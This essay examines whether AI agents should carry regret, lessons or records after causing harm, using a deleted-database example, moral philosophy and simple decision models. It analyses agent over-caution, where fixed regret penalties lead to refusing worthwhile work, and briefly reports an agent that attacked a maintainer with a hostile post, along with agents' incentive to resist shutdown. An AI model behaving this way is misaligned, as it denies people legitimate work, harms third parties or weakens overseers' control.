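# Should AI agents carry lasting traces of harms they caused?

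## What it means for an AI agent to carry a trace of harm

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. It works from the results, often for hours with nobody checking each step. Some of its actions cause harm, and a trace of harm is anything the agent keeps from such an event that can affect its later choices. Engineers who build memory for agents decide which traces survive, sometimes without realizing it. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about people, and hospitals know a good deal about what happens to staff who have injured a patient.

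Suppose an agent maintains a software company's databases. On 3 March, while cleaning up old tables, it deletes one that the company's inventory lists as test data. Nobody has opened the table for ninety days, and forty earlier clean-ups under the same rule went well. But the table held a customer's records, which the customer opens only once a year, at the end of March, and no backup exists. The agent had good reason to think the deletion was safe, but it still destroyed the customer's records.

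What could it keep? One possibility is a record, a factual account of what happened, in a log or memory file:

> 3 March, 02:14: ran the clean-up of tables unread for 90 days. Deleted archive_07, which the inventory listed as test data. It held 41,000 customer records and had no backup. The customer reported the loss on 31 March.

A lesson is a rule or changed estimate drawn from the harm, and the agent can use it without recalling the event:

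> A "test" label and a lack of recent reads do not show that a table is unused. Before deleting a table, restore its backup once and ask the listed owner. If both checks pass, delete the table.

Carried regret is a trace that goes on weighing on choices after the agent has drawn the lesson:

> I destroyed records that a customer had left in my care. I trusted the label because it looked right. I can't bring the records back, and I remember that loss whenever I am asked to delete a table.

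Carried regret doesn't imply conscious feeling, and it doesn't have to be a story. A fixed penalty that the agent counts against every future deletion would qualify. Mopgar (2026), in *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, compared such formats in a simulated trading task. Three agents had the same history of two losses, $8,000 and then $30,000. The first received only the amounts and matching penalty scores, and the second received a plain account of the two trades. For the third, a language model turned each loss into a first-person passage ("I moved with certainty I had not earned") and added it to a life story that never resets and is included in every later prompt. Mopgar describes the passage as "not a lesson or policy".

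A lesson changes an agent's estimate of risk, while carried regret adds a fixed penalty for acting. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a database table. Let *B* be the benefit of deleting it, *p* the chance that it holds live data, and *L* the loss if it does. An agent with no trace deletes the table when *B* > *pL*. If the clean-up is worth $40, a lost archive costs $100,000, and the agent puts *p* at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10, so it deletes. A lesson might raise its estimate for unchecked tables to 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $100 and rules out deletion. But the lesson also includes checks that can lower *p* to 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss to $1, after which the agent can go ahead. With carried regret, the agent deletes only when *B* > *pL* + *r*, where *r* stays the same however good the checks were. If *r* is $50, the agent refuses the clean-up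 even after checking. This is over-caution, which means refusing or restricting actions whose expected benefit exceeds their risk.

But suppose the listed owner approves requests without looking at them. The true chance of disaster is then still 1 in 1,000, the agent believes it is 1 in 100,000, and the $50 of regret stops a deletion that the lesson would have let through. So a good deal turns on how far one can trust the agent's corrected estimates. (A first-person story is messier than a number. It might make the agent check more carefully, or refuse, or merely sound sorry while doing exactly what it did before.)

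### Where a trace can sit

Many agents keep nothing between sessions. A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its context, the text it is currently processing. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says the context window holds everything the agent knows about a session. When the session closes, the model no longer has that text. It also loses its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, points out that whatever they encoded has no influence on the next conversation. The weights remain, but the session has not changed them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, call language models static because their weights cannot change quickly, and treat memory as the part that lets an agent adapt. Without memory, the database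 agent that starts work on 4 March knows no more about archive_07 than a fresh copy of the same model would.

In the example, the customer noticed the loss four weeks after the session had closed. An agent cannot keep a trace of a harm it never hears about, so somebody has to tell it.

Hu and colleagues write an agent's choice as *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where the action *a* depends on what the agent observes (*o*), what it retrieves from memory (*m*), and the task (*Q*). The memory term can be empty. Filling it takes one step that forms memories from raw events, another that merges, corrects or discards them, and a third that retrieves the relevant ones when the agent chooses. A trace of harm has to make it through all three steps to affect what the agent does. The entry about archive_07 might stay intact in a log for years without affecting any choice, because no search for "clean-up of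 unused tables" retrieves it.

The simplest place to keep a trace is the model's current context. If the customer had complained ten minutes after the deletion, the whole episode would have stayed in context for the rest of that night's work, then disappeared when the session ended.

A memory file lasts beyond a single session. Claude Code starts each session with an empty context, then loads instructions that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself, partly from users' corrections. Anthropic advises users to add an instruction when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's index of notes load at the start, so a warning on line 250 is left out. The agent opens more detailed notes when it needs them. Old session transcripts are deleted after a retention period, but the notes stay until a person or the agent edits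 or deletes them, so a lesson can outlast the full record it came from. A loaded note also doesn't bind the agent. Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration", and for an action that must never happen it points users to a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

A trace can also be a numerical variable that the agent's software checks before the agent acts. This idea predates language-model agents. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin describes an "ethical adaptor" that he and Patrick Ulam built in 2009 for simulated military robots. It used a mathematical model of guilt to change a robot's behaviour after unexpectedly high battle damage, making a repeat less likely.

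Developers can also train the model on the episode, which changes its weights. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls the result implicit experience, while explicit experience stays in text that people can read and edit. Implicit experience takes up no room in the context and takes no extra work to retrieve. Glover tested a method between storing text and changing weights, using a small model with one billion parameters. The method saves the pattern of emotion-related activity from an episode, such as a frightening one, and adds it back into a late layer of the model when a new situation resembles the old one. The prompt and weights stay the same, but the model processes the new situation with part of the old state present.

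Finally, people may keep the trace outside the agent, in an incident register. Hospitals do something similar when a patient is injured. They hold a morbidity and mortality conference or conduct a root cause analysis, and the findings belong to the institution. A register affects an agent's choices only when someone acts on it, by rewriting the agent's instructions, correcting the inventory or withdrawing the permission to delete.

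These places differ most in how easily people can see and correct a trace. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), another survey, makes the same point about agent memory in general. Anyone at the company can open a memory file and delete "ask the listed owner" once that owner has left, but nobody can do this to a habit that training has spread across the weights. The survey also warns that badly governed memory gathers stale assumptions and misleading habits, and a rule written in the week after a disaster seems likely to become one of them.

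*Memory as Ledger, Not Scar*, Maconochie's 2026 essay on two years of using Claude, distinguishes two kinds of trace: "A ledger records. A scar changes the tissue." Maconochie considers an agent's memory a ledger because it is a text file that the software puts back into the context and the user can delete, and because reading a warning in it doesn't make the agent warier. The essay limits this description to present designs and allows that later ones could work differently. The distinction is useful, but it conflates where a trace is stored with how strongly it affects behavior. Text in the context does change what a model does next (otherwise instructions would not work), so a memory file might make an agent wary, or much too wary, without changing its weights. Mopgar's life story, for example, is stored as a ledger, but its designer intends it to act like a scar.

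### Words for what people carry

Much of the evidence about living with past harm comes from nurses and doctors, and the terms in that literature overlap enough to cause confusion.

Agent-regret is the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the regret a person feels about harm they caused, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. In *Adverse Moral Selection*, Nikolic (2026) points out that this driver feels something that an equally careful driver who kills no one does not, and that Williams considers the feeling appropriate.

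A second victim is a clinician psychologically harmed by involvement in an error or injury to a patient, who is the first victim. The physician Albert Wu introduced the term in 2000. *An Evidence and Consensus-Based Definition of Second Victim* (Vanhaecht, Seys and colleagues, 2022) widened it to any health care worker directly or indirectly involved and negatively affected by the event, but excluded those who acted recklessly or maliciously. Some patient advocates and physicians dislike the term because it seems to excuse the clinician from answering for what happened.

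Moral distress is distress at being unable to do what one judges right. In Andrew Jameton's original account, a nurse knows the right course but the institution makes it nearly impossible to follow. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) traces this account through the later literature. Moral residue is what stays with a person after moral distress or a compromised choice is over. Some researchers suspect that it builds up from one episode to the next, which is called the crescendo effect. Burnout is a work syndrome of emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people one serves (depersonalisation) and a reduced sense of accomplishment. *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (World Health Organization, 2019) attributes it to chronic workplace stress, restricts the term to work and does not class it as a medical condition.

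The database agent's case is closer to those of the lorry driver and the second victim than to moral distress in its usual sense. A nurse whose hospital will not let her stop a futile treatment sees the harm coming and cannot prevent it. The agent was free to do right, did what it had reason to think right, and caused the harm by its own action. The second victim is also a close parallel because Vanhaecht and colleagues trace most patient safety incidents to flaws in the organisation, much as a wrong label in the inventory led to the deletion.

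The literature blurs this distinction, however. VanderWeele and colleagues define moral distress broadly enough to include the distress of people who have done wrong, people who witnessed it, and people caught in dilemmas. A finding about "moral distress" may therefore concern nurses who were prevented from doing what they thought was right, nurses who did harm, or both, and readers can tell which only by checking the questions the researchers asked.

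### Rival answers, and what would count as improvement

Writers on or near this question give roughly three answers. Mopgar argues that an agent should carry regret, because a sense of what it destroyed will guide it in situations that a penalty or a bare fact would not cover. Others would keep only the lesson. *From Storage to Experience*, which is about agent memory in general and not about harm, favours extracting general rules from particular episodes, because even a corrected episode, stored whole, can mislead an agent when the context changes slightly. The third answer leaves the burden with accountable people. Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care physician and bioethicist, argues in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (Undark, 2026) that an agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage, so a publicly named person who authorised the agent must carry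 the remaining burden.

The last answer is compatible with either of the others. The company could name an engineer who is accountable to the customer and still give the agent either a rule about backups or a story. The sharper dispute is over whether anything besides the rule should keep influencing the agent's choices once it has the rule.

A trace improves an agent if it leads to fewer repeated harms without more refusals of acceptable work. Counting harms alone would favor an agent that never deletes anything. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 clean-up requests, of which 990 are safe and 10 resemble the one that went wrong. Without a trace, it carries out all of them and destroys ten archives. With a good lesson, it might destroy one archive and refuse no safe requests. With heavy regret, it might destroy none but refuse 600 safe requests. At the prices used earlier, 600 refusals cost $24,000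 and one archive costs $100,000, so the company might well prefer the agent with heavy regret. If an archive were worth $10,000, it would not. Choosing between the two agents therefore requires putting a value on both kinds of error. Needless restrictions should count as refusals too, for example when an agent asks a manager to approve the deletion of a scratch table it made itself an hour ago.

Mopgar's trading test has this two-sided form. After their losses, all the agents are offered a high-risk trade and a moderate one. Mopgar writes that any competent model should refuse the first, so the informative result is whether the agent still takes the second. A test like this can score both sides because the experimenter decided beforehand which offer was acceptable. This is harder for a company watching its own agent. Someone will eventually complain if the agent destroys an archive, but nobody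 learns whether a table it declined to delete could have been deleted safely.

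## Philosophical arguments about regret that outlasts the lesson

In "Moral Luck" (1976; revised text reproduced on the website Information Philosopher), Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver was sober and attentive, that his speed was safe, and that the child darted out in front of him. No rule about brakes or speed would have saved the child, so the driver has nothing to learn from the accident. If something ought to stay with him, its value can't be that it teaches him to drive better.

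Williams distinguishes agent-regret from the regret that anyone can feel on hearing of the accident. Anyone can wish that it hadn't happened, but the driver also thinks about how he might have acted otherwise, and he may want to do something for the family that would count, at least symbolically, as making amends. A passenger next to him in the cab has no such thoughts unless the passenger starts to think that he could have prevented the accident. To tell the two feelings apart, Williams supposes that somebody else has paid the premiums on an insurance policy and that the victim will receive the money. If this news settles the driver's unease, he was treating the harm as a loss that somebody had to bear. If he still feels that he must do something, he has agent-regret.

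Under this test, the answer for archive_07, the customer table that the database agent deleted, depends on what was lost. Williams accepts that people can leave some losses to the insurer. If the 41,000 records were old invoices and an insurer paid the customer $100,000, most people would consider the matter closed once the agent had its new rule about backups. But money would not settle the matter if the records were the only scans of letters from soldiers who died.

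Williams argues that a rational person should feel this regret because nobody can separate what they meant to do from what they happened to do and still have a recognisable history as an agent. He calls it "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings, but accepts that they can become irrational and self-punishing. He thinks other people are right to ease the driver's regret by consoling him and moving him toward the position of a spectator, though they would have doubts about a driver who got there too easily. Mopgar's life story for a trading agent never resets, and nothing in its design does what these people do for the driver.

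A later passage in the essay helps the other side. In decisions that belong to an ongoing series, Williams writes, regret depends more on how well a person deliberated than on how one case turned out. The database agent had forty successful clean-ups behind it and was making decisions of this kind. (So was the lorry driver, who presumably drove every day. What sets him apart seems to be the kind of loss.)

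### Duties that survive a conflict

Williams had already argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that regret can also last when someone must break one obligation to keep another. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can get his fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter. As commander he ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill her.

Suppose a database agent's server is failing and it has time to copy only one of two customers' archives. It ought to save archive A and it ought to save archive B, but it cannot do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, shows how two common principles turn this into a contradiction. The agglomeration principle combines the two duties into a duty to save both archives. The principle that "ought" implies "can" rules out that duty, because saving both is impossible. Williams keeps "ought implies can"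 and gives up agglomeration, because someone in a conflict thinks that they ought to do each thing but doesn't think that they ought to do both. Beirlaen finds this too crude, since ordinary reasoning needs agglomeration. For example, if a man must either fight or do alternative service, and must not fight, he has to combine these two duties to conclude that he must do the service. Beirlaen would therefore combine duties only when a person can fulfil them together. On either proposal, the agent's duty to the customer whose archive it didn't copy remains after the choice.

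When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false, and a person who learns which one is false drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams held that rationality requires people to see conflicts of belief as ultimately eliminable, but does not require this for ethical conflicts. This distinction helps sort traces of harm. The agent deleted archive_07 because it falsely believed the table held test data, and once it has corrected that belief, it has nothing left of the belief to carry. In the case of the failing server, the agent believed nothing false but has an unmet duty, and the practical question is what it should now do for that customer.

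Williams also argued that if regret is appropriate even after the best available choice, the unmet duty must have been real. Terrance McConnell, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, sets out the objection that this assumes what it should prove. Unlike regret, guilt includes the belief that one did wrong. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but can still be sure she did right. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, instead attributes the self-reproach to frustrated deliberation. People deliberate on the assumption that they will reach a verdict they can act on, and an apparent dilemma frustrates that aim whether or not the dilemma is genuine.

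An agent's designer can leave much of this dispute open. McConnell cites W. D. Ross's case of someone who does no wrong by breaking a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need, but who should still make it up to the person they let down. The agent can likewise record that "we still owe customer B an explanation and help with rebuilding" before anyone settles whether moral dilemmas exist.

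Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that the remainder is useful, because guilt after a dilemma gives people a reason to change the circumstances that lead to dilemmas. She counted a set of rules as consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. A dilemma then shows only that circumstances made the rules conflict, not that the rules are faulty, and people can often change circumstances. Patricia Greenspan illustrates the view with a doctor who has two equally needy patients and can save only one. The moral code requires him to save each, and a second-order principle requires him to avoid such situations. Greenspan agrees that the conflict can be real, but finds it implausible that this doctor is guilty whichever patient he saves.

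Marcus's argument is the most promising one for the claim that regret improves decisions, because it concerns an earlier decision, whether to prevent a dilemma from arising. Having lost customer B's archive, the agent will choose no better between two archives next time, but somebody could pay for a second backup so that it never has to choose. However, the agent can store the lesson "keep two backups" without any regret. Guilt might add pressure to spend the money, but that helps only if whoever feels the pressure can spend it. An agent with no budget would be closer to the nurse who sees what ought to happen and can't bring it about.

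Greenspan later defended guilt on related grounds. Moral rules have to be simple enough to teach, Greenspan argued, so they will sometimes forbid every available action. When that happens, guilt takes the place of obeying the broken rule and preserves its power to motivate. The idea has some appeal when applied to an agent that has just broken a rule for good reason, since it may find the next exception easier to justify.

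### Two drivers who learn the same lesson

In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) changes the lorry case so that there is something to learn. Two drivers have put off having their brakes checked, which makes an accident ten percent more likely. One of them kills a child who runs into the street. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning and immediately makes an appointment for his brakes. Wolf stipulates that both have learned their lesson for good. But the driver who killed the child also has nightmares, wants to do something for the family, and cannot drive for many weeks, while the lucky driver takes his lorry out the same day he reads about the accident.

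Wolf holds that two equally careless drivers deserve equal blame, even if only one of them kills a child. She would still be appalled if the driver who killed the child felt no more than the lucky one, and she would suspect a psychological imbalance if the lucky one had the nightmares. She explains this with a virtue she has no name for, a willingness to take more responsibility for the results of one's acts than a bystander could fairly assign. A person with this virtue offers to pay for a vase they knocked over even if it is unclear whose fault that was. People can take too much responsibility as well as too little, and the amount, the time and the person all have to be right.

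Wolf gives two reasons for calling it a virtue to take responsibility for harm beyond one's blame. It resembles generosity, since it leads people to give more than justice requires. It also expresses an acceptance that people affect one another by accident all the time. The unlucky driver who killed a child might reason that thousands of others are just as negligent, and that he is no more a murderer than they are. He may be right about the blame, but it disturbs Wolf that he treats only his own will as part of who he is, and the child's death as separate from him.

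Wolf's example is a problem for anyone who wants to use regret as a safety device. Both men fix their brakes, so the nightmares aren't needed to get the brakes fixed, and they keep one man off the road for weeks. If he drove an ambulance, patients would suffer from his absence. Wolf defends regret by appealing to what he owes the family and what kind of person he is. She also appeals to a claim about psychic health in "beings like ourselves", and it's hard to know what that would mean for an agent that starts each session with an empty context.

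### The case against a second misery

In Part IV of the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza denied that repentance is a virtue or comes from reason. He wrote that a person who repents is wretched twice over, overcome first by a bad desire and then by sadness about it. He also argued that reason can move people to do anything that a passion can. A driver who would check his brakes out of guilt could instead check them because he clearly understands what bad brakes do.

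Rüdiger Bittner took up the argument in "Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?" (1992). As Briley summarises it in *The Normative Justifications of Regret* (2019), regret is impractical and unreasonable because it only adds another pain to the original one. Bittner thinks a person can see that they did wrong, repair what they can and act differently from then on without needing to feel miserable. For the database agent, that would mean keeping a record, trying to restore the data and learning a lesson, but removing the $50 penalty on every deletion.

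Other philosophers object to regret in particular circumstances. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, argues that nobody should regret a decision that was justified when they made it. By this standard, Wolf's careless drivers have something to regret, but the agent that deleted archive_07 does not. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, argues that a truly admirable agent would not feel guilt, remorse or regret about a dilemma, although these are usually considered the right response. John Rawls had argued more generally that rational planners should act so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. Williams replied that the choice partly shapes the later self who judges it. His reply is persuasive for his own example of a man who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. It is less persuasive for a routine clean-up, which doesn't change the agent's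 standards.

There are at least two good replies to Bittner. R. Jay Wallace's starts from what it is to value something. Holroyd (2017), in *On Regretting Things I Didn't Do and Couldn't Have Done*, describes Wallace's view of regret as an "intention-like state" that looks backward but is bound up with how a person goes on valuing things. If that is right, the pain of regret is hard to separate from the recognition of what one did. If someone says they valued a friendship, wrecked it and feel nothing about it, we doubt that they valued it. Bittner could answer that people show what they value by what they do next, and this answer seems stronger for a machine than for a person. We take a lack of feeling as a sign of a lack of concern because feeling and concern go together in human beings, and nobody has shown that they do in a language model.

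Spinoza himself gave the other reply. He conceded that because people seldom live by reason, repentance does more good than harm, and that those who feel it are easier to bring to reason in the end. On this view, regret is a substitute for good judgement, so it is more useful to an agent the worse the agent's judgement is, as in the earlier case of the owner who approves deletions without looking. But a mandatory backup would also deal with poor judgement, while letting the agent continue to delete tables.

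Human guilt may also be a poor model for AI agents. McConnell describes Bill, who is driving safely and with the right of way when a seven-year-old on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming, but feels guilty anyway. McConnell finds this understandable because people cannot easily adjust their guilt to match their responsibility. He suggests that moral emotions are automatic responses that probably evolved because they promote social harmony. A designer who gave an agent guilt like Bill's would therefore be copying a response that does not reliably track fault. An older version of McConnell's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry added that such guilt is "not a bad thing", since it likely makes people more cautious, sensitive to their responsibilities and empathetic. The current version omits that sentence. McConnell gave no evidence for this prediction,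 and more caution is an improvement only for people who were not cautious enough.

### What the victim is owed

Even if regret never improves a later decision, a defender could say that the driver owes it to the child's parents. Williams gives this view some support in his discussion of political choices that were right overall but cheated or injured somebody. He argues that the people who were cheated have a justified complaint and may refuse a justification that everyone else properly accepts.

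Bittner's side can reply that the parents' complaint would be answered by actions, such as compensation, an explanation and a change of practice. The parents gain nothing from the driver's nightmares and may never hear of them. People also make amends where there is no guilt. McConnell borrows an example from Simon Blackburn, in which a coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team and still takes time to encourage Belinda and give her tips.

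The reply is that an apology means something only if the person making it regrets what happened. Parents who received a graceful letter would feel cheated if they learned that the driver had dictated it over lunch without a thought for their child. This seems right about people, and it gives a reason for regret that has nothing to do with future driving. But it also makes the value of the regret depend on whether it is real. If the database agent feels nothing, a paragraph about how it remembers the loss gives the customer words but no regret. In that case, the argument from debt is a reason for somebody at the company to regret the loss and say so, rather than a reason to give the agent a regretful story.

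The agent can keep acting on the practical part of what it owes the customer. The customer opens the archive every March, so the agent could keep a standing note to restore the new archive from backup each February and confirm to the customer that it is intact. The note outlasts the lesson, so it counts as carried regret, but it applies only to this customer and doesn't make the agent more reluctant to delete other tables.

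### Whether a named human can carry all of it

Adam Schiavi's March 2026 essay in Undark starts from a case in which an agent harmed someone directly. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent built on the OpenClaw platform. The agent looked into Shambaugh's background and published a post that portrayed the rejection as prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that the agent had acted on its own, with little oversight. Schiavi worries that giving agents legal personhood would make this excuse official, and calls the result "responsibility laundering".

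He borrows the idea of moral residue from clinical ethics and holds that ethics includes taking responsibility for what remains after a justified decision. An AI agent cannot do this, he argues, because it cannot be punished, ask forgiveness, or go through the aftermath in which people hold one another responsible. The task falls instead to a named person, the "human-of-record", who sets the agent's limits, can switch it off at any time, and answers for its actions even when it exceeds those limits. Wolf's virtue suits this person well. One of her examples is an agency head who offers to take the blame for harm that the agency's practices caused.

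None of this rules out a functional trace in the agent. Schiavi's premises concern who can be punished or forgiven, while a trace is a cause of later behaviour. It makes sense to fit a crane with a device that locks it after an overload until somebody inspects it, even though nobody would punish a crane. Schiavi also overstates the premise that an agent cannot repair damage. An agent that takes down a false post or restores a table has repaired some damage, even though it cannot answer to the victim.

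His argument does limit the form that a trace should take. If the company forwarded the agent's first-person regret to the customer, it would look as if somebody had already accepted the blame, which would also launder responsibility. Schiavi also wants the owner to be able to stop an agent without any moral bargaining, and points to formal research in which agents that pursue objectives can have an incentive to resist shutdown. A debt to a customer is an objective that shutdown would leave unfinished, so the named human should be able to take over or cancel a standing note like the one about February.

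Having a human carry the regret instead of the agent doesn't settle how much regret there should be. An engineer who lies awake over archive_07 may withdraw the agent's permission to delete anything, and the company would then be as over-cautious as if the agent had carried the regret itself.

### When many copies share one model

The session that deleted archive_07 has closed. The agent that now runs the clean-up uses the same weights, and so do copies at other companies that have never lost a table. Should the harm be attributed to the closed session, the current agent, or every copy with those weights?

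Williams limits agent-regret to a person's own past actions or, at most, those in which "he regards himself as a participant". A later session at the same company, with the same memory file, permissions and customers, could fairly count as a participant because it is carrying on the work in which the harm happened. A copy at a hospital in another country shares only the tendency to trust a "test" label. Like Wolf's lucky driver, it is equally prone to the mistake but has so far avoided the result. By Wolf's reasoning, that tendency should be corrected, but the copy would have no reason to be distressed about the harm.

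This suggests that lessons should travel between copies and carried regret should stay where the harm occurred. Training regret into the shared weights would do the opposite, and give every copy the burden of a driver who had killed someone. (Training can of course spread a lesson too, if the developer can keep the two apart.)

Penalties for past harms also add up when copies of an agent share a memory. Suppose 100 copies make a million deletions between them, and each copy loses one archive worth $100,000. If they record counts in the shared memory, pooling improves their estimate of the risk, which is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss per deletion is then $10, so a clean-up worth $40 should go ahead. If each copy instead adds a $50 penalty, the total comes to $5,000 on every deletion and all the copies stop cleaning up, although the risk is exactly what the agent had assumed before any harm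 occurred. A designer could average the penalties, but would then have to explain what the average measures.

McConnell reports the view that a collective can have obligations only if it has, or should have, a central standpoint from which it makes decisions. Copies that never communicate have no such standpoint, so on this view they probably owe the customer nothing as a group. The developer that trains the model has one, and so does a company that manages a fleet of agents from one place, so any duty we assign to "the model" probably belongs to one of them.

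### Whether building regret could wrong the agent

Spinoza and Bittner were advising people who already had the capacity for regret. An AI agent's designer decides whether to build that capacity in, and researchers have already proposed giving agents "suffering states". If the agent can suffer, its designer inflicts the second misery of regret, and does so needlessly if a lesson alone would have prevented the same harms.

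How strongly the objection applies depends on the format of the trace. There is no more reason to call a $50 term in a cost formula a pain than to call the price of disk space one. A first-person story is harder to judge, since a text about anguish isn't evidence of anguish, and nobody knows much about what the text does inside the model that reads it. The objection applies more directly to the method Glover tested, which adds saved emotion-related activity back into a model, though Glover's model was very small.

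Raising a child who can feel guilt is an imperfect comparison for building an agent that can. Hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the child, but parents have no way to raise a child with a conscience and no capacity for guilt, while a designer may be able to build such an agent. If Wallace is right that valuing something already involves being open to regret, then a feeling agent that cared about its customers would regret harming them whatever its designer intended, and the only way to spare it would be to build one that didn't care. If Bittner is right, the designer could build an agent that cared about its customers but didn't feel the pain of regret.

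Even someone who agrees with Wallace should object to regret that never eases. Williams and Wolf both want people to comfort the driver. If there is a real chance that an agent can suffer, it is hard to defend giving it a story that returns at full strength with every prompt and that nobody may revise. The agent's designer should at least let the story fade or let a person end it.

### Fitting regret and useful regret

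Regret over harming someone is fitting when the agent did harm that person in that way, and useful when it improves the agent's decisions. It can be one without the other. The driver in Wolf's story has fitting regret, but it isn't useful because it keeps him off the road. Suppose instead that an engineer writes a false entry into a new agent's memory, saying that it lost an archive that never existed, and that the agent then makes fewer mistakes without refusing more safe requests. Its regret would be useful but not fitting, because it never lost an archive.

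Williams and Wolf argue mainly that regret is fitting, and Bittner denies that it is reasonable. Marcus comes nearest to connecting whether regret is fitting with whether it changes behavior, since she thinks that fitting guilt gives people a reason to prevent the next dilemma. Researchers can observe whether people then act on that reason. They can count errors and refusals among nurses, surgeons and software agents that carry traces of a past harm and compare them with those that carry only the lesson, though such counts won't show what a driver owes the parents of a child he has killed.

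## Mathematical models and simulations of learning after harm

Counting errors and refusals among real nurses or agents is slow, and those who have caused a harm usually differ from the rest in other ways too. In a mathematical model, a researcher can give two agents the same task and the same luck but different traces, and work out which one ends up choosing better. Such models leave out nearly everything else, but even very simple ones have shown that an agent can become over-cautious without any regret, just by keeping an accurate record and acting on it.

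### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain described a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed how a learner that reacts much less strongly to a bad experience can also come to avoid something harmless.

Suppose an agent has bad luck with an action, underestimates its value, and switches to something else. The agent then gets no new results that could correct the estimate. An agent that has good luck overestimates the action's value but keeps using it, so ordinary results soon bring the estimate down. Experience therefore leaves many underestimates uncorrected, a bias called the hot stove effect. Denrell and March found that this effect discourages agents from choosing risky or new options. The habit of repeating whatever has worked is enough to produce this reluctance, which people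 often attribute to timidity or a dislike of change.

The company that owns the database agent might also have a reporting job that sometimes hangs. The agent can restart it, which saves $40 of staff time, but one restart in ten destroys someone's unsaved work, which costs $200. The expected loss per restart is $20, so restarting is worthwhile, as it would be at any harm rate below 20%. The agent doesn't know the true rate, so it follows a rule that seems sensible. It keeps an accurate count of the harms and permanently stops restarting the job once the observed rate exceeds 20%.

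If an agent first loses work on its first, second, third or fourth restart, its observed loss rate is 100%, 50%, 33% or 25% respectively. All of these are above 20%, so the agent stops restarting. The chance of four restarts without a loss is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so about 34% of agents give up a worthwhile action within four restarts. Others give up later, because a second loss before the tenth restart or a third before the fifteenth also takes the rate above 20%. With unlimited restarts, 44% of agents would eventually give up.

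None of these agents finds out. An agent whose first restart went wrong has a record that reads "1 restart, 1 loss". The record is true, and in five years it will be exactly the same. Somebody checking the agent for harm will see a clean history since the accident and may well conclude that it has learned its lesson. (A surgeon who gave up an operation after one bad outcome could fall into the same trap.)

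A small carried regret makes this worse. Suppose that after its first loss the agent counts an extra $10 against every restart. If it knew the true harm rate, it would still go ahead, since $20 plus $10 is less than $40. But it doesn't know the rate, and now stops when the observed rate passes 15%. A loss in any of the first six restarts is enough, so 47% of agents stop that early, before they have a good estimate of the true rate. If restarts had destroyed work 30% of the time, the same $10 would have saved the company some money by stopping the agent sooner.

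### When the agent only cuts back

After a bad first impression, most agents and people use an option less rather than dropping it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that this occasional use does not eliminate the resulting bias.

In Denrell's example, an option pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then tries it ten more times if the average of those two payoffs is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learner then averages all the payoffs it received. Across many learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141 rather than zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

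A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a total of 2. If it then takes ten more payoffs, which add zero on average, its final average is about 2/12, or one sixth. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 takes only one more and ends at about −2/3, so the bad start affects the final average more than the good one does. Because both starts were equally likely, the average over all learners falls below the true average payoff of zero.

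Denrell proves the same result for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better first impression always leads to more trials, and also for learners who give extra weight to recent results. The bias is larger when payoffs are more variable. With a standard deviation of 5, the final average is −0.705. Enough further trials would remove the error, but an agent that has cut back on trials takes a long time to complete them.

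The bias reverses when a bad start leads to more trials. If engineers ran ten tests after every failed restart and one after every clean restart, their agents would end up slightly too confident. Fixing the number of tests before seeing any results removes both biases.

Even among ideal Bayesian learners, most end up with beliefs that are too low, although Denrell shows that their beliefs are right on average. A Bayesian learner starts with an expectation about options of this kind and revises it according to the amount of evidence, so two bad results count for less than twelve. In the same example of two trials followed by ten or one, 53.4% of these learners finish with a negative belief about their option, and 57.7% do when the payoffs are noisier, even though all of them know that only half of such options are bad. The average is still right because the pessimists have seen little evidence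 and so hold mild beliefs, while some of the optimists hold strong ones.

An agent with a memory file should therefore include the sample size in its note. "One loss in four restarts" shows a later session how little evidence the agent had, while "Restarts lose work 25% of the time" reads like a finding. Knowledge from before the harm also helps. If the agent starts with the equivalent of one loss in ten earlier restarts, a loss on its first use raises the estimate only to 2 in 11, or 18%, and it keeps using restarts. It now stops within the first four restarts only if at least two of them lose work, which happens to about 5% of agents instead of 34%.

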